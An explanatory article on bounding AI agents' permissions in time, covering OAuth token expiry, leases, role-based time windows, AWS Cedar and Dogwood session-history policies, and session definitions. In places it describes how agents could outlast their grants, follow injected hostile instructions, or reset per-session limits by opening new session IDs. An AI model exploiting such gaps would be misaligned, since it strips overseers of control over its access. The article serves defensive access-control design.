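# Time-limited permissions and session bounds for AI agents

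## What an agent is given: permission, scope and time

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may query a database, start a server, send an email or run code, and it needs permission for each from whoever controls the system. An organisation can limit what that permission covers (one table, say, rather than the whole database) and how long it lasts (two hours, or until the task is over). Methods for setting both limits long predate language models, but the time limit matters more for agents than it did for people or ordinary programs.

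An imaginary company wants to move its customer table from an old database to a new one. On Monday at 14:00 it hands the job to an agent and expects the work to take two hours. The job needs more than a single copy command, so the agent creates a temporary server to run the copy and a database password that lets the server write to the new database. It sets up a nightly copy job to catch records that customers change while the old database is still in use. It also starts a sub-agent, a second agent working under the first, to compare the two tables. Nobody at the company listed these four things beforehand, though all of them are reasonable.

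### From a tool call to a credential

A language model only produces text. The program around it supplies a list of tools with descriptions, and the model answers with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The program executes the request and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any such request that makes a system outside the model read, write, compute or transmit something, so even reading the customer table counts. Servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now provide many of these tools. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

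The database that receives a request can check only the credential that comes with it, not the model or the conversation behind it. A credential is a token, key or password that proves a grant. A grant is one act of giving a permission, and its scope is the set of resources it covers and the operations it allows on them.

The simplest credential is an API key, a long secret string that a service issues to a customer. Anyone who presents the string gets its access. Surapani and colleagues point out that the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief with a copy, and that the key does not record what task it was for or when that task should end. In practice, the key usually works until someone remembers to delete it.

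The main alternative is OAuth 2.0. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, wrote it to replace the habit of giving third-party applications one's own password, and complained that this habit left owners unable to restrict either the duration of the access or the part of their data it reached. The procedure runs roughly as follows, with the agent in the place of the application:

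1. The agent asks the owner of the resource for permission.
2. The owner approves, usually through an authorization server, which is a service that issues tokens.
3. The agent exchanges the proof of approval for an access token.
4. The agent presents the access token to the server that holds the data, which checks it and answers.

An access token stands for "a specific scope, lifetime, and other access attributes", so it limits both what an agent can do and for how long. Hardt's sample token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour, but the database move takes two. If the authorization server also issued a refresh token, a second credential used only to obtain new access tokens, the agent can get another hour without going back to a human. An agent that should have stopped can renew its access in the same way, so a short-lived access token is weak evidence that the permission is short-lived.

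It helps to distinguish the permission from the tokens that prove it. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives them separate expiration times. In its example, a user grants access for ten days, and the server requires the application to exchange its refresh token at least once every seven days. An exchange on day 2 gives the application another seven days, but one on day 7 gives it only three, because the user's permission ends on day 10 and no token may last longer than that.

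Watson wrote the draft because OAuth 2.0 has no rule on when refresh tokens expire. The original standard is looser about time than about scope in another respect too. If the scope of a token differs from what the application asked for, the authorization server must state the difference, whereas Hardt only recommends that it state the token's lifetime. (Hardt is strict about the one-time code that some applications exchange for a token: it must expire shortly after issue, and the recommended maximum is ten minutes.)

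### How a permission ends

A grant can expire automatically at a limit set in advance. Leases, which lapse unless the holder renews them, and idle timeouts, which end access after a period of disuse, are both forms of expiry. Someone can also end a grant early by revoking it.

Revocation is the more powerful tool in emergencies, but someone has to notice the reason for it and know which credentials to withdraw. Surapani and colleagues judge this harder for agents than for departing employees, who leave once, on a date the personnel office knows. An agent should lose access when its task finishes, a user cancels the workflow, someone changes its prompt or model, a credential leaks, or its pattern of calls becomes unusual, and several of these could happen in one afternoon.

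Expiry and revocation have no effect unless something checks for them. Complete mediation is the condition that every relevant action passes through the check that enforces the grant. The standard statement of it is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which made it one of eight design principles. The paper also warns against gaining speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind that result may have changed. For example, if the new database checks a password at login and then leaves the connection open until Thursday, a deadline of 16:00 on Monday stops new connections but doesn't close the existing one.

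Agent tooling partly meets the condition. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an agent's software to send its token with every web request to a tool server, and requires the server to refuse an expired token. But authorization is optional in the protocol, and the rules are not meant for tools that communicate with the agent through standard input and output, as tools on the same machine usually do. Those tools take their credentials from the local environment.

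### Least privilege, and the part of a grant that people leave blank

Saltzer and Schroeder are better known for another of their eight principles, least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that the principle leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

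Read literally, the principle of least privilege already implies a time limit, because a completed job requires no privileges. But engineers mostly apply it to scope. The Model Context Protocol, for example, explains least privilege as requesting only the scopes that the intended operations need. When a server rejects a request for lack of scope, the agent's software should request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. Keeping the old scopes is sensible because a token without them could break work still in progress, but the procedure only adds scopes and never removes them.

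It is useful to write a grant as four parts:

**grant = (resource, operation, conditions, lifetime)**

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes access control in three familiar terms: the resources an agent can reach, the operations it can perform on them, and the conditions attached. A grant also has a lifetime, which differs from a condition because it ends the grant. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a user who wants to permit access to a file only on weekdays between 9:00 and 16:00. Under that condition, a request at 17:00 fails, but the same request succeeds the next working morning, and would still succeed during those hours years later, because the condition sets no end date.

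Limits on scope, however fine, fill in the first three parts and leave the fourth blank. Let *G* be the set of permissions the agent holds and *N(t)* the set that the remaining work needs at time *t*. A careful administrator can make *G* equal to *N(0)*, so that the grant is minimal at the start. *N(t)* shrinks as the agent finishes its steps, though it can grow for a while if the agent discovers that it needs a server, and it is empty when the job ends. *G* stays the same throughout, so the excess, everything in *G* that is not in *N(t)*, grows to the whole of *G*. Because the policy's text hasn't changed, it still looks narrow and sensible to someone who reviews it a month later.

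Zhou and Zhang require that *A(π) ⊆ G*, meaning that the permissions *A* required by a plan *π* must lie within those available under the current grant, *G*. This is the right test for whether a plan may go ahead, but it will not reveal permissions that remain after the work is done, because a finished plan requires none and so passes for any *G*. Zhou and Zhang address time separately, warning that delayed operations may outlast the approvals behind them.

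### Tuesday, 14:00

Suppose the company limited its policy to narrow resources and operations and attached conditions, but set no lifetimes for the permissions. The move succeeded on Monday evening, and the company's website now writes to the new database. A day after the start, the policy would still allow the following.

| Resource | Operation | Condition | Still allowed on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
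| Customer table, old database | Read | From the company network only | Reading every customer record again |
| Customer table, new database | Insert and update | From the company network only | Overwriting records that customers have changed since the move |
| One project in the cloud account | Create and run a server | One small server at a time | Keeping Monday's server running, or replacing it |
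| Accounts on the new database | Create an account with a password | Access to the customer table only | Using Monday's password, or making another |
| Job scheduler | Create and run a job | Copy jobs only | Running the nightly copy, tonight and every night |
| Sub-agents | Start a sub-agent | No permissions beyond the agent's own | Further work by the sub-agent, or by a new one |

None of the requests in the last column breaks the policy. Each would arrive with a valid credential, pass the check and produce a log entry much like Monday's. Some could still do damage. For example, the nightly job copies from the old database, which the website no longer updates, so it may replace a customer's new address with the previous one.

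That column mixes three failures. First, the agent runs too long. The company expected two hours of work, but a day later the agent or its sub-agent is still looking for things to compare and correct. Second, a permission outlasts the step that needed it. This can happen within the two hours, since the agent needed the right to create a server for perhaps the first ten minutes, and a 16:00 deadline for the whole job would leave that right open for the remaining 110. Third, the agent leaves resources behind, in this case the server, the password and the scheduled job.

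Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. If the company stops the agent on time, the server still runs and adds to the bill. If the agent's access token expires, the password it created still works, because the database checks that password independently and has no record that it was created for a two-hour task.

### Why people and fixed programs caused less trouble

People keep old permissions too, and companies have long had to remove them. But a database administrator doing the same job on Monday would see that it was finished, log out and go home. The person supplied much of the time limit, so access systems didn't have to state it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, similarly notes that traditional OAuth deployments often assumed fairly short interactions between users and applications, while agent tasks may run for long periods and need additional privileges along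 the way.

Ordinary programs can run for years without logging out, frequently on very old passwords. This is tolerable because they do the same thing each time. A conventional service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, runs what Surapani and colleagues call "a stable program against predefined resources". A reviewer can read the code of a backup script and find out nearly everything it will ever do with its access. This isn't possible with an agent because, as Zhou and Zhang explain, its flow of control isn't fixed in code as it is in conventional systems. The agent works it out as it runs, from language that mixes instructions with outside material. A leftover permission is then available to whatever plan the agent forms next, and an email or web page written by a stranger may have influenced that plan. Surapani and colleagues note that a call that is valid as the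 first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes standing permissions for routine work where the stakes are low and mistakes are easy to reverse, because this reduces friction. It reserves access limited to the immediate task's duration for high-stakes domains such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. A table of customer records in a live database is probably closer to the high-stakes group. But a two-hour limit doesn't protect the table from an agent that ruins it at 14:05, so the company still depends on the other three parts of the grant for that protection.

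## Ways to limit a permission in time

"Two hours" is too vague for a computer to enforce. The company might mean that access ends at 16:00 whatever happens, when the copy finishes, or once the agent has been inactive for a while. The choice matters a good deal if the agent crashes at 14:20 or the copy is only 80% done at 16:00, though nobody will notice the difference if the move goes smoothly.

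### Six rules a checker can apply

In the rules below, *t* is the time at which a request arrives.

With a *fixed expiry*, the checker allows a request at time *t* only if *t < e*, where *e* is a moment set in advance, such as 16:00 on Monday. The checker needs a clock and the value of *e*, but it needs no information about the work. This stops an agent that is still correcting records on Tuesday. But if the agent finishes at 15:10 on Monday and then reads an email containing hostile instructions, it can still use its access to follow them until 16:00.

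An *idle timeout* keeps a permission valid while *t − u < d*, where *u* is the time of the last use and *d* is the longest acceptable gap, say 15 minutes. If the agent crashes at 14:20, its access is gone by 14:35. An agent that keeps using the permission never reaches the limit, so a sub-agent that compares the tables every ten minutes could keep its access for years. The rule can also interrupt legitimate work, because the agent may have no reason to call anything while the temporary server spends forty minutes copying rows.

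A *time-of-day window* allows requests only when *a ≤ clock(t) < b*, on every day or on chosen days. If the company sets the window from 14:00 to 16:00, a nightly copy at 02:00 fails, but the agent can write to the table again on Tuesday at 14:00. Strictly speaking, a window is a condition rather than a time bound, like Saltzer and Schroeder's weekday rule. Products don't always separate the two. Turnkey's *Time-based policies*, the documentation of a company that manages cryptographic keys, puts recurring windows in the same `time` field as one-shot windows, which are fixed expiries with a start time.

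For a *lease*, the test is *t < r + L*, where *r* is the time of the last renewal and *L* is the term. A lease resembles an idle timeout, but ordinary use doesn't extend it. The holder must request a renewal, which the issuer can refuse. With ten-minute leases, the company can stop the agent by declining the next renewal, and a crashed agent loses its access automatically. An agent that works too long but renews on time keeps its access unless the issuer has a reason to refuse. Watson's ten-day permission with seven-day refresh tokens is a lease inside a fixed expiry, so it can't be renewed endlessly.

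A *limit on uses* requires no clock. The checker allows a request if *n < N*, where *n* is the number of uses so far and *N* is the maximum. This suits the creation of the temporary server, because with *N* = 1 the permission ends once the agent has created its server, rather than lasting until 16:00. But if the agent finds a spare server and doesn't need to create one, the unused permission will still be valid on Tuesday. The company also has to decide what counts as a use. If failed attempts count, a network error can use up the only one allowed. If only successes count, two simultaneous attempts may both get through, because neither has succeeded when the checker reads the count.

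Finally, a grant can *end on an event*. The checker allows requests until a particular event appears in its records, such as a successful comparison of the two tables. This matches the need for access more closely than a fixed end time, since access ends at 15:10 if the work does. But if the event never occurs, for example because the sub-agent crashes halfway through the comparison, the grant stays open indefinitely. An agent that reports its own task complete effectively chooses its own deadline, so a signal from elsewhere, such as the website's switch to the new database, would be safer.

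Most real policies combine several of these limits. For example, a permission might end at 16:00 or when the comparison succeeds, whichever comes first. The agent then loses access as soon as the comparison succeeds, and still loses it at 16:00 if the comparison never does.

### Leases, roles and usage control

Leases come from research on file storage. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) wanted workstations to keep local copies of files without ever using an outdated one. They defined a lease as a contract for "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". In their example, a workstation with a ten-second lease on a program file can run its own copy during that time without contacting the file server, because the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval. When somebody installs a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If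 one has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for that lease to expire before installing the new version.

Leases are attractive for agents because they lapse when messages stop, whereas revocation often depends on a message reaching every system that honours the permission. Leases also make recovery simple. A file server that restarts after a crash needs a record of only the longest term it had granted, and it delays all writes for that long. Similarly, if a company's token issuer loses its records but never granted a lease longer than ten minutes, all the old leases will have expired ten minutes later.

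Clocks complicate this slightly. A lease is shorter for its holder than for the server that granted it, and Gray and Cheriton give the holder's term as

**t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)**

Here *t_s* is the term at the server, *m_prop* is the time a message spends travelling, *m_proc* is the time each machine takes to process it, and *ε* is an allowance for disagreement between clocks. If delivery takes a tenth of a second and the clocks may differ by one second, the holder can use a ten-second lease for 8.9 seconds. The loss of 1.1 seconds is negligible in a two-hour grant, but it could use up more than half of a two-second one.

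The paper's design handles "non-Byzantine" failures, meaning crashes and lost messages, but not machines that misbehave. It relies on the workstation's software to stop using its copy after ten seconds. An agent deserves less trust, so the database that holds the customer table has to check the lease itself. For renewal, Gray and Cheriton analysed leases that the holder extends when it next uses the file. If a background process instead renews the agent's lease every five minutes, the lease will stay active even if the agent has been stuck for an hour.

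Time-of-day windows entered access control mainly through roles. In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a role and the role to people or programs. *TRBAC* (Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, 2001) added the periodic enabling and disabling of roles, with exceptions for individual users. A research blog's notes on the paper, also titled *TRBAC* (2010), give the example of part-time staff who may work only between 9:00 and 13:00 on working days.

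The model, now 25 years old, also has "role triggers", which change one role when another changes, either immediately or after a delay. The company could use a trigger to end the agent's permission on an event, by disabling the agent's role as table mover when the website's role on the new database is enabled.

TRBAC puts time limits only on the enabling of roles. Joshi, Bertino and colleagues generalised it to cover durations and the assignment of users and permissions to roles. This is useful if several agents share a role, because the company can end one agent's membership after two hours and leave the role available to the rest.

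A permission may expire while an operation is under way. Access control systems traditionally checked permission once, when the request arrived. In 2004 Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published a model of *usage control*, in which the system can keep checking permission for as long as the use continues. In their model, the use itself can also change the facts that the decision depends on, such as a prepaid balance or a count of uses.

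Suppose the agent starts a copy at 15:50 that will take until 17:00. A checker that acts only on requests would let it finish. With usage control, the database would check again during the copy and could stop it at 16:00. The company would then have a partly filled table, so it should decide beforehand whether the database keeps or removes the copied rows.

### Amazon's rules on clock time

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore, a product for running agents that lets customers specify most of these bounds. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, and a policy engine decides whether each call may pass. Customers write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. The engine denies calls by default and allows one only if a `permit` rule applies to it and no `forbid` rule does. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026)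 explains that the language model proposes calls but has no part in enforcement.

The engine supplies the current time with each request as `context.system.now`, for use in rules based on clock time. AWS's guide to time-based policies gives three forms: a range of dates (a fixed expiry), a range of hours that recurs daily (a time-of-day window), and both together.

These rules are short but easy to get slightly wrong. AWS's example for allowing refunds only during January 2025 requires a time before 23:59:59 on the 31st, so it leaves out the last second of the month. The guide's February example avoids this by ending at midnight on 1 March. All times must be in UTC, and the engine doesn't convert time zones. If a company in Berlin writes a daily window of 14:00 to 16:00, the window runs from 15:00 to 17:00 local time in winter and from 16:00 to 18:00 in summer.

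For the database move, the company could permit writes from 14:00 to 16:00 on that Monday only. But Cedar evaluates each request separately, with no record of earlier ones. A rule based only on the time therefore can't distinguish an agent that is still copying at 15:30 from one that finished at 15:10 and moved on to another task.

### Dogwood and rules on session history

AWS released a second policy language, Dogwood, in August 2026 to deal with this. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood adds conditions on what the agent has already done. AWS's *Temporal policies* reserves "temporal" for rules that depend on the history of a session, and "time-based" for rules that depend on the clock.

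The history consists of events recorded by the service. It records a *request* when it authorises a call, a *response* when the tool returns successfully, and an *error* when the engine denies the call or the tool fails. Every event contains the call's inputs, and a response also contains the call's outputs. Before Cedar decides, the Dogwood interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against these events and passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the request.

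Two operators do most of the work. InfoQ traces Dogwood to metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events and the time between them. In the usual semantics of that logic, they mean the following:

- `formerly within w: A` is true if some event matching *A* occurred no more than *w* ago.
- `B since within w: A` is true if some event matching *A* occurred no more than *w* ago, and *B* has held at every event after it, up to and including the current one.

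"Formerly" is the special case of "since" in which *B* is always true. Implementations can differ on whether an event exactly *w* old still counts. *LEANGUARD* (2026), another policy system for agents, has the same two operators, named ONCE and SINCE. It includes a proof, written in the proof assistant Lean, that its evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the formula.

AWS illustrates "formerly within" with an agent that sells shares. The rule permits a sale only if selling the same number of shares of the same stock was approved within the previous hour. Suppose the agent gets approval at 14:00 to sell 100 shares of one company, and everything afterwards happens in the same session.

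| Time | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | Sell 100 shares | Allow | A matching approval is 20 minutes old |
| 14:25 | Sell 150 shares | Deny | The approval was for a different number |
| 14:40 | Sell 100 shares again | Allow | The same approval is still under an hour old |
| 15:05 | Sell 100 shares | Deny | The approval is 65 minutes old |

Whoever approved the sale of 100 shares may be surprised that the 14:40 sale brought the total to 200. The rule limits how old an approval can be, but not how often the agent can use it.

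AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses "since within" in a rule that permits a transfer of funds only if an approval occurred within the last hour and no transfer has completed since. If the approval comes at 14:00 and the agent requests a transfer at 14:10, the engine allows it because no transfer has completed since the approval. The service records a response when that transfer succeeds. A second request at 14:20 fails because a transfer has now completed since the approval. If a new approval arrives at 14:30, the agent can make one more transfer.

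The rule has to check for completed transfers, because the history includes the request that the engine is currently deciding on. If requested transfers counted, every transfer would block itself. But parallel calls can get past a rule that counts only completed transfers. InfoQ recounts AWS's warning about a $5,000 cap. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive together, a rule that adds up completed transfers finds none and allows all three, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. The single-use rule seems to have the same weakness, since two transfers sent together after one approval would probably both pass before either completed. The company could add a `forbid` rule against a second transfer request within a minute, but a second transfer could still pass if the first took longer than a minute to complete.

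AWS's example has a more basic weakness. The "approval" is a call to a tool that looks up an account balance, which the agent can make at any time. An agent that looked up the balance before each transfer could make any number of transfers. AWS presumably meant the lookup as a stand-in, but a real deployment would need a tool that waits for approval from a person, or at least from a system outside the agent's control.

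The same pattern works well for the database move. In simplified notation, the company could write:

```
permit   insert_rows
when     no completed confirm_move
since    (within 2 hours) a completed approve_move
```

A manager's approval at 14:00 starts the permission, and a successful confirmation at 15:10 ends it. If no confirmation arrives, the permission expires at 16:00. One condition thus sets both a fixed expiry and an end triggered by an event. The condition covers only calls that pass through the gateway, so it wouldn't stop the temporary server, which writes directly to the new database with its own password.

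Putting the time limit in a `forbid` rule instead of a `permit` rule makes the prohibition expire rather than the permission. For example, a rule that forbids `insert_rows` if the move was confirmed within the last 24 hours blocks writes from 15:10 on Monday until 15:10 on Tuesday, after which any general permission to write applies again. AWS requires a window in every temporal condition and accepts none longer than 24 hours. It uses the expiry deliberately in a "cool-down" rule, which prevents a second transfer within a minute of the last.

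A new session begins with an empty history. A `permit` rule that depends on an earlier approval then permits nothing, which is safe, but a `forbid` rule that counts calls starts again from zero. Because the caller supplies the session's identifier, AWS warns customers not to rely on such counts as a hard limit. Adding or updating a temporal policy also ends the active sessions and clears their history. If an administrator does this at 15:00, the agent loses its 14:00 approval.

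AWS also limits each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, and each policy to three temporal operators. The 24-hour window is the quota most likely to cause problems. A three-day job whose rules depend on an approval needs a new approval each day, and no temporal policy can set a limit of one full copy per week. Clock rules don't have this restriction, so a company can give a long job an end date in plain Cedar and use Dogwood for the individual steps. The company can also run a temporal policy in log-only mode first to see what the policy would have denied.

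Dogwood has another drawback. Ordinary Cedar policies are simple enough for automated reasoning tools to analyse, but InfoQ reports that policies with temporal conditions are not, which is why AWS made a separate language. Others will face the same trade-off. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains why NVIDIA's software for confining agents should adopt Cedar. Among its reasons are that a program can always determine how two Cedar policies compare, and that Cedar offers a path to temporal policies. If OpenShell adds temporal policies the way Dogwood does, it will have to give up some of the ability to compare policies automatically.

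Running the rules also requires a trustworthy log. AWS's published interpreter is for testing the language, not for production. According to InfoQ, an organisation would have to add reliable timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage, and separation between customers' histories. A correct rule gives the wrong answer if the clock is wrong or an approval is missing from the log.

FORGE, a policy system for agents described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), tracks the history of several agents and the dependencies between their actions, but its language has no built-in support for time. Users must handle timestamps by hand to set a rate limit, and the paper lists temporal operators as future work.

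So far, the evidence for history rules mostly concerns what the rules can express rather than how well they work in use. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used the existing monitoring program MonPoly to check policies such as "export data only if the consent is less than 24 hours old". The same export was allowed or flagged depending only on the age of the consent. In another test, which used an invented log of 20 events in a smart building, MonPoly flagged all six actions that violated the history rules and cleared the seven that complied. The researchers wrote these logs themselves, and they say the timed examples demonstrate a property of the policy language, not accuracy in the field.

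### Just-in-time access and zero standing privileges

Security teams are more likely to say they want "just-in-time access" or "zero standing privileges" than to discuss individual expiries and events. Both terms are reactions against standing access, which *AWS Dogwood* (McDaniel, 2026) describes as the usual result of creating a long-lived key.

With just-in-time access, an agent receives a permission when it needs it and loses it soon afterwards. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and putting the time limit on its roles, tokens or approvals. The agent normally has a minimal baseline role, gets more access when a workflow requires it, and returns to the baseline automatically when the workflow completes. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* similarly calls for automatic revocation when the operation completes or the session expires.

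As in the `insert_rows` rule, an approval starts the permission, and either completion or a fixed expiry ends it. The expiry matters because the task may never finish, and Microsoft warns that "temporary access that lacks an expiry mechanism becomes permanent access in practice". AWS suggests credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, so a two-hour move would also need at least one reissue, which in effect adds a lease. Microsoft also asks every downstream service to recheck roles and scope on each call, which amounts to complete mediation.

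*Zero standing privileges* is a stricter condition, under which no privileged permission exists except during such an activation. The privileged part of the grant *G* is empty before the approval and after the activation ends. Just-in-time access alone doesn't guarantee this, because the baseline role is always there. Whether a company meets the condition depends partly on what it calls privileged. It might well put read access to the customer table in the baseline, reasoning that reading changes nothing, although a leak of that table could be very expensive.

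Even under zero standing privileges, the agent can still request access at any time. If the company approves requests automatically, an agent following hostile instructions at three in the morning can ask for write access and get it. The company gains a log entry and a shorter-lived credential, which are useful, but the agent can still reach the table at any hour. If a person approves every request instead, Monday's move would need separate decisions on the server, the password, the nightly job and the sub-agent, perhaps all within the first fifteen minutes, and that person may be approving without reading by the fourth request.

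## What a session is for an agent, and when it runs too long

Dogwood's rules apply only to the history of the current session, so a company that relies on them has to know when one session ends and the next begins. Engineers use "session" to mean at least five different things, and in the database move, each one ends at a different time.

### Five meanings of "session"

People use "session" to mean any of five things. A *login* lasts from when a program proves its identity until it must do so again. A *conversation* is the exchange of messages between a person and the agent. A *running process* is the agent's program executing on one machine. A *task* is the work that somebody asked for. The *life of a credential* is the period during which a token or password works.

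Suppose the two customer tables match at 15:10 on Monday.

| Meaning | In the database move | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Moving the customer table | Monday 15:10, when the comparison succeeds |
| Running process | The agent's program on a rented machine | Monday 15:25, because the host stops idle machines after 15 minutes |
| Login | The agent's login to the company's cloud account | Monday 22:00, because the account ends logins after eight hours |
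| Conversation | An employee's chat with the agent | Still open when the employee returns to it on Tuesday at 9:00 |
| Life of a credential | The password for the new database | Never, because nobody set an end |

When an agent finishes a task on Monday night, its session is over in one sense, but its password still works. *SoulAuth* (KunYuan et al., 2026) therefore gives logins, credentials, client software and running programs separate lifecycles. It ties them all to one lasting identity, so that a log still attributes Monday's actions to the same agent after its password has changed.

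For limiting permissions, it is more useful to define a session more narrowly, as a bounded run of an agent's actions that a system treats as one unit for permission and logging. In AEGIS's *AIAM-1* (2026), a draft standard for agent identity, each session has a goal, an expiry time, a list of permissions and an accountable party, and the system must deny any action that falls outside these.

### Resumed, restored and scheduled sessions

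On Tuesday at 9:00 the employee reopens Monday's chat and asks the agent to correct a customer's postcode. The model receives Monday's messages again, so the chat looks to the employee like the same session. Under the AEGIS draft it must be a new one, because an ended session can never restart. The new session may refer to the old one but doesn't inherit its permissions. This seems right, since Monday's approval was for moving a table, not editing customers' records.

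A harder case is an agent restored from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state that lets it continue after a crash. Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint at 14:10, creates the temporary server at 14:12 and crashes at 15:30. The restored agent has no record of the server and may create another. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that restored agents can repeat actions that already took effect, including payments. The usual protection against repeated requests may not help, because the model writes the request again and the new version may not match the old one. A limit of one server would stop the second request, but only if the count is stored outside the checkpoint. The deadline must also be stored outside it, and the session's clock and log must keep running when the agent's memory goes back to 14:10.

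Some runs have no user present. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists schedules and background sessions among the features of current coding agents. If the company schedules an agent to check the nightly copy at 02:00, no conversation marks the start and end of a session, and the agent may use a service account that stays logged in for months. The company can still treat each night's run as a session, as long as the scheduler opens it under a grant from a named person.

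Memory is the hardest case for the definition. If an agent saves a note on Monday and loads it into a new session the following week, the new session satisfies the definition because it has its own permissions and log, even though the note still affects what the agent does. A session in this sense limits what an agent may do without restricting where its ideas come from.

### Who may open a session

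In Amazon's product, the start of a session matters as much as its end. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the customer's application makes up an identifier (ID) and sends it with each request. The first request with a new ID creates the session. Nobody can close a session explicitly. It expires after 24 hours without activity and has no maximum lifetime.

In AWS's example, a rule allows three transfers per session. A user sends $500, $200 and $1,000, and the gateway denies a fourth transfer of $50. If the application then sends the same request under a new session ID, the count restarts at zero and the transfer goes through. The gateway rejects requests without an ID when temporal policies are in force. But AWS warns that an application that creates a new ID for every request effectively switches those policies off, because no request then has any history.

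Changing the policy can have a similar result, because it ends open sessions and AWS tells customers to start new ones. Suppose the agent has made its three transfers and the administrator then lowers the limit to two. The application opens a new session with an empty history, so the agent can make two more transfers, for a total of five.

Resets matter even more for rules that protect data. AWS describes a healthcare agent that, after reading a patient's record, may not call outside services for the rest of the session. A company could apply the same rule to its customer table. But a new session ID lifts the restriction without clearing the agent's conversation, which may still contain customers' addresses.

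The opposite mistake is a session that never ends. If the agent that checks the nightly copy uses one fixed ID and each run takes 20 minutes, the session is idle for only 23 hours and 40 minutes between runs and never reaches the 24-hour idle limit. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that the service deletes events after 24 hours. The session could therefore be months old but would contain only the last day's events.

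AWS recommends a new session ID for each conversation. For work with several steps, it suggests an ID per task, and for limits that should apply across conversations, such as ten transfers a day, a stable ID per user. It also ties every session to the caller's authenticated identity, so two callers who send the same ID get separate histories. On a gateway without authentication, they share a history, and AWS describes temporal policies there as only advisory.

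If a rule allows *N* actions per session and the caller can open *m* sessions, the caller can perform *N × m* actions. A per-session limit therefore doesn't constrain an agent that can open sessions freely. Either someone else has to open them, or the system has to count by something the agent can't replace, such as the user or the bank account. Amazon partly prevents agents from choosing their own sessions. When a request passes from the gateway to an agent on Amazon's own machines and back, the session ID travels in a signed token that the agent can't alter. The application therefore still chooses the session, though presumably not if the agent also has the credentials to call the gateway directly.

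AEGIS sessions can't be renewed, so an agent that needs more time must go through the same authorization process as at the start. In the draft's example, a security agent has a session from 8:00 to 16:00 for sorting alerts. At 14:00 it finds signs of a break-in, declares its goal complete, and gets a second session from 14:05 to 22:00 for the investigation. Neither session is longer than eight hours, but the agent can work for up to fourteen, so the safeguard depends on how carefully someone examines the request for the second session.

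### Should sessions be short?

The case for limiting the length of a session has four premises:

1. The longer a session runs, the more chances the agent has to make a serious error.
2. People pay less attention as it goes on.
3. Material from early in the session, including instructions planted by an attacker, keeps influencing later steps.
4. Ending the session removes that influence.

Each is plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

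To tell whether longer sessions lead to more errors, we should compare one long session with several short ones that do the same work, since the company needs the table moved either way. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple model of the risk in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the task would take a human. Under this model, splitting the work into short sessions doesn't help. An agent with a 71% chance of completing a two-hour task has an 84% chance of completing each half, so its chance of completing both is still 71% (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.71).

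Splitting the work helps only if the risk rises during a session and a fresh session starts from a low risk again. A common formula for this is the Weibull curve:

**S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)**

*S(t)* is the chance of getting through *t* hours without failing, *s* sets the time scale, and *k* determines the shape. Over the session, the risk of failure stays constant if *k* = 1, rises if *k* is greater than 1, and falls if *k* is less than 1. Suppose again that one two-hour session succeeds 71% of the time, and that splitting the work adds no overhead. With *k* = 1.5, two one-hour sessions both succeed 78% of the time. With *k* = 0.7, both succeed only 65% of the time, because the agent goes through the riskier early period twice.

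Later analysts fitted this curve to agents' results and found values of *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, which would count against short sessions. However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such data can't show whether the risk falls during a task. The data measure how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, but tasks also differ in difficulty, so the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones. The curve then flattens as if the risk were falling, even if the risk is constant or rising within every run.

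Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a task are equally hard when more steps follow. In four preregistered experiments, Zhao gave two open models the same synthetic task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps every time. The largest part of the effect came from longer lists in the prompt, which for one model added only 144 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The extra difficulty was present from the start, so it doesn't look like fatigue. This is a reason to give the agent smaller tasks with less material in the prompt, since a deadline doesn't reduce either.

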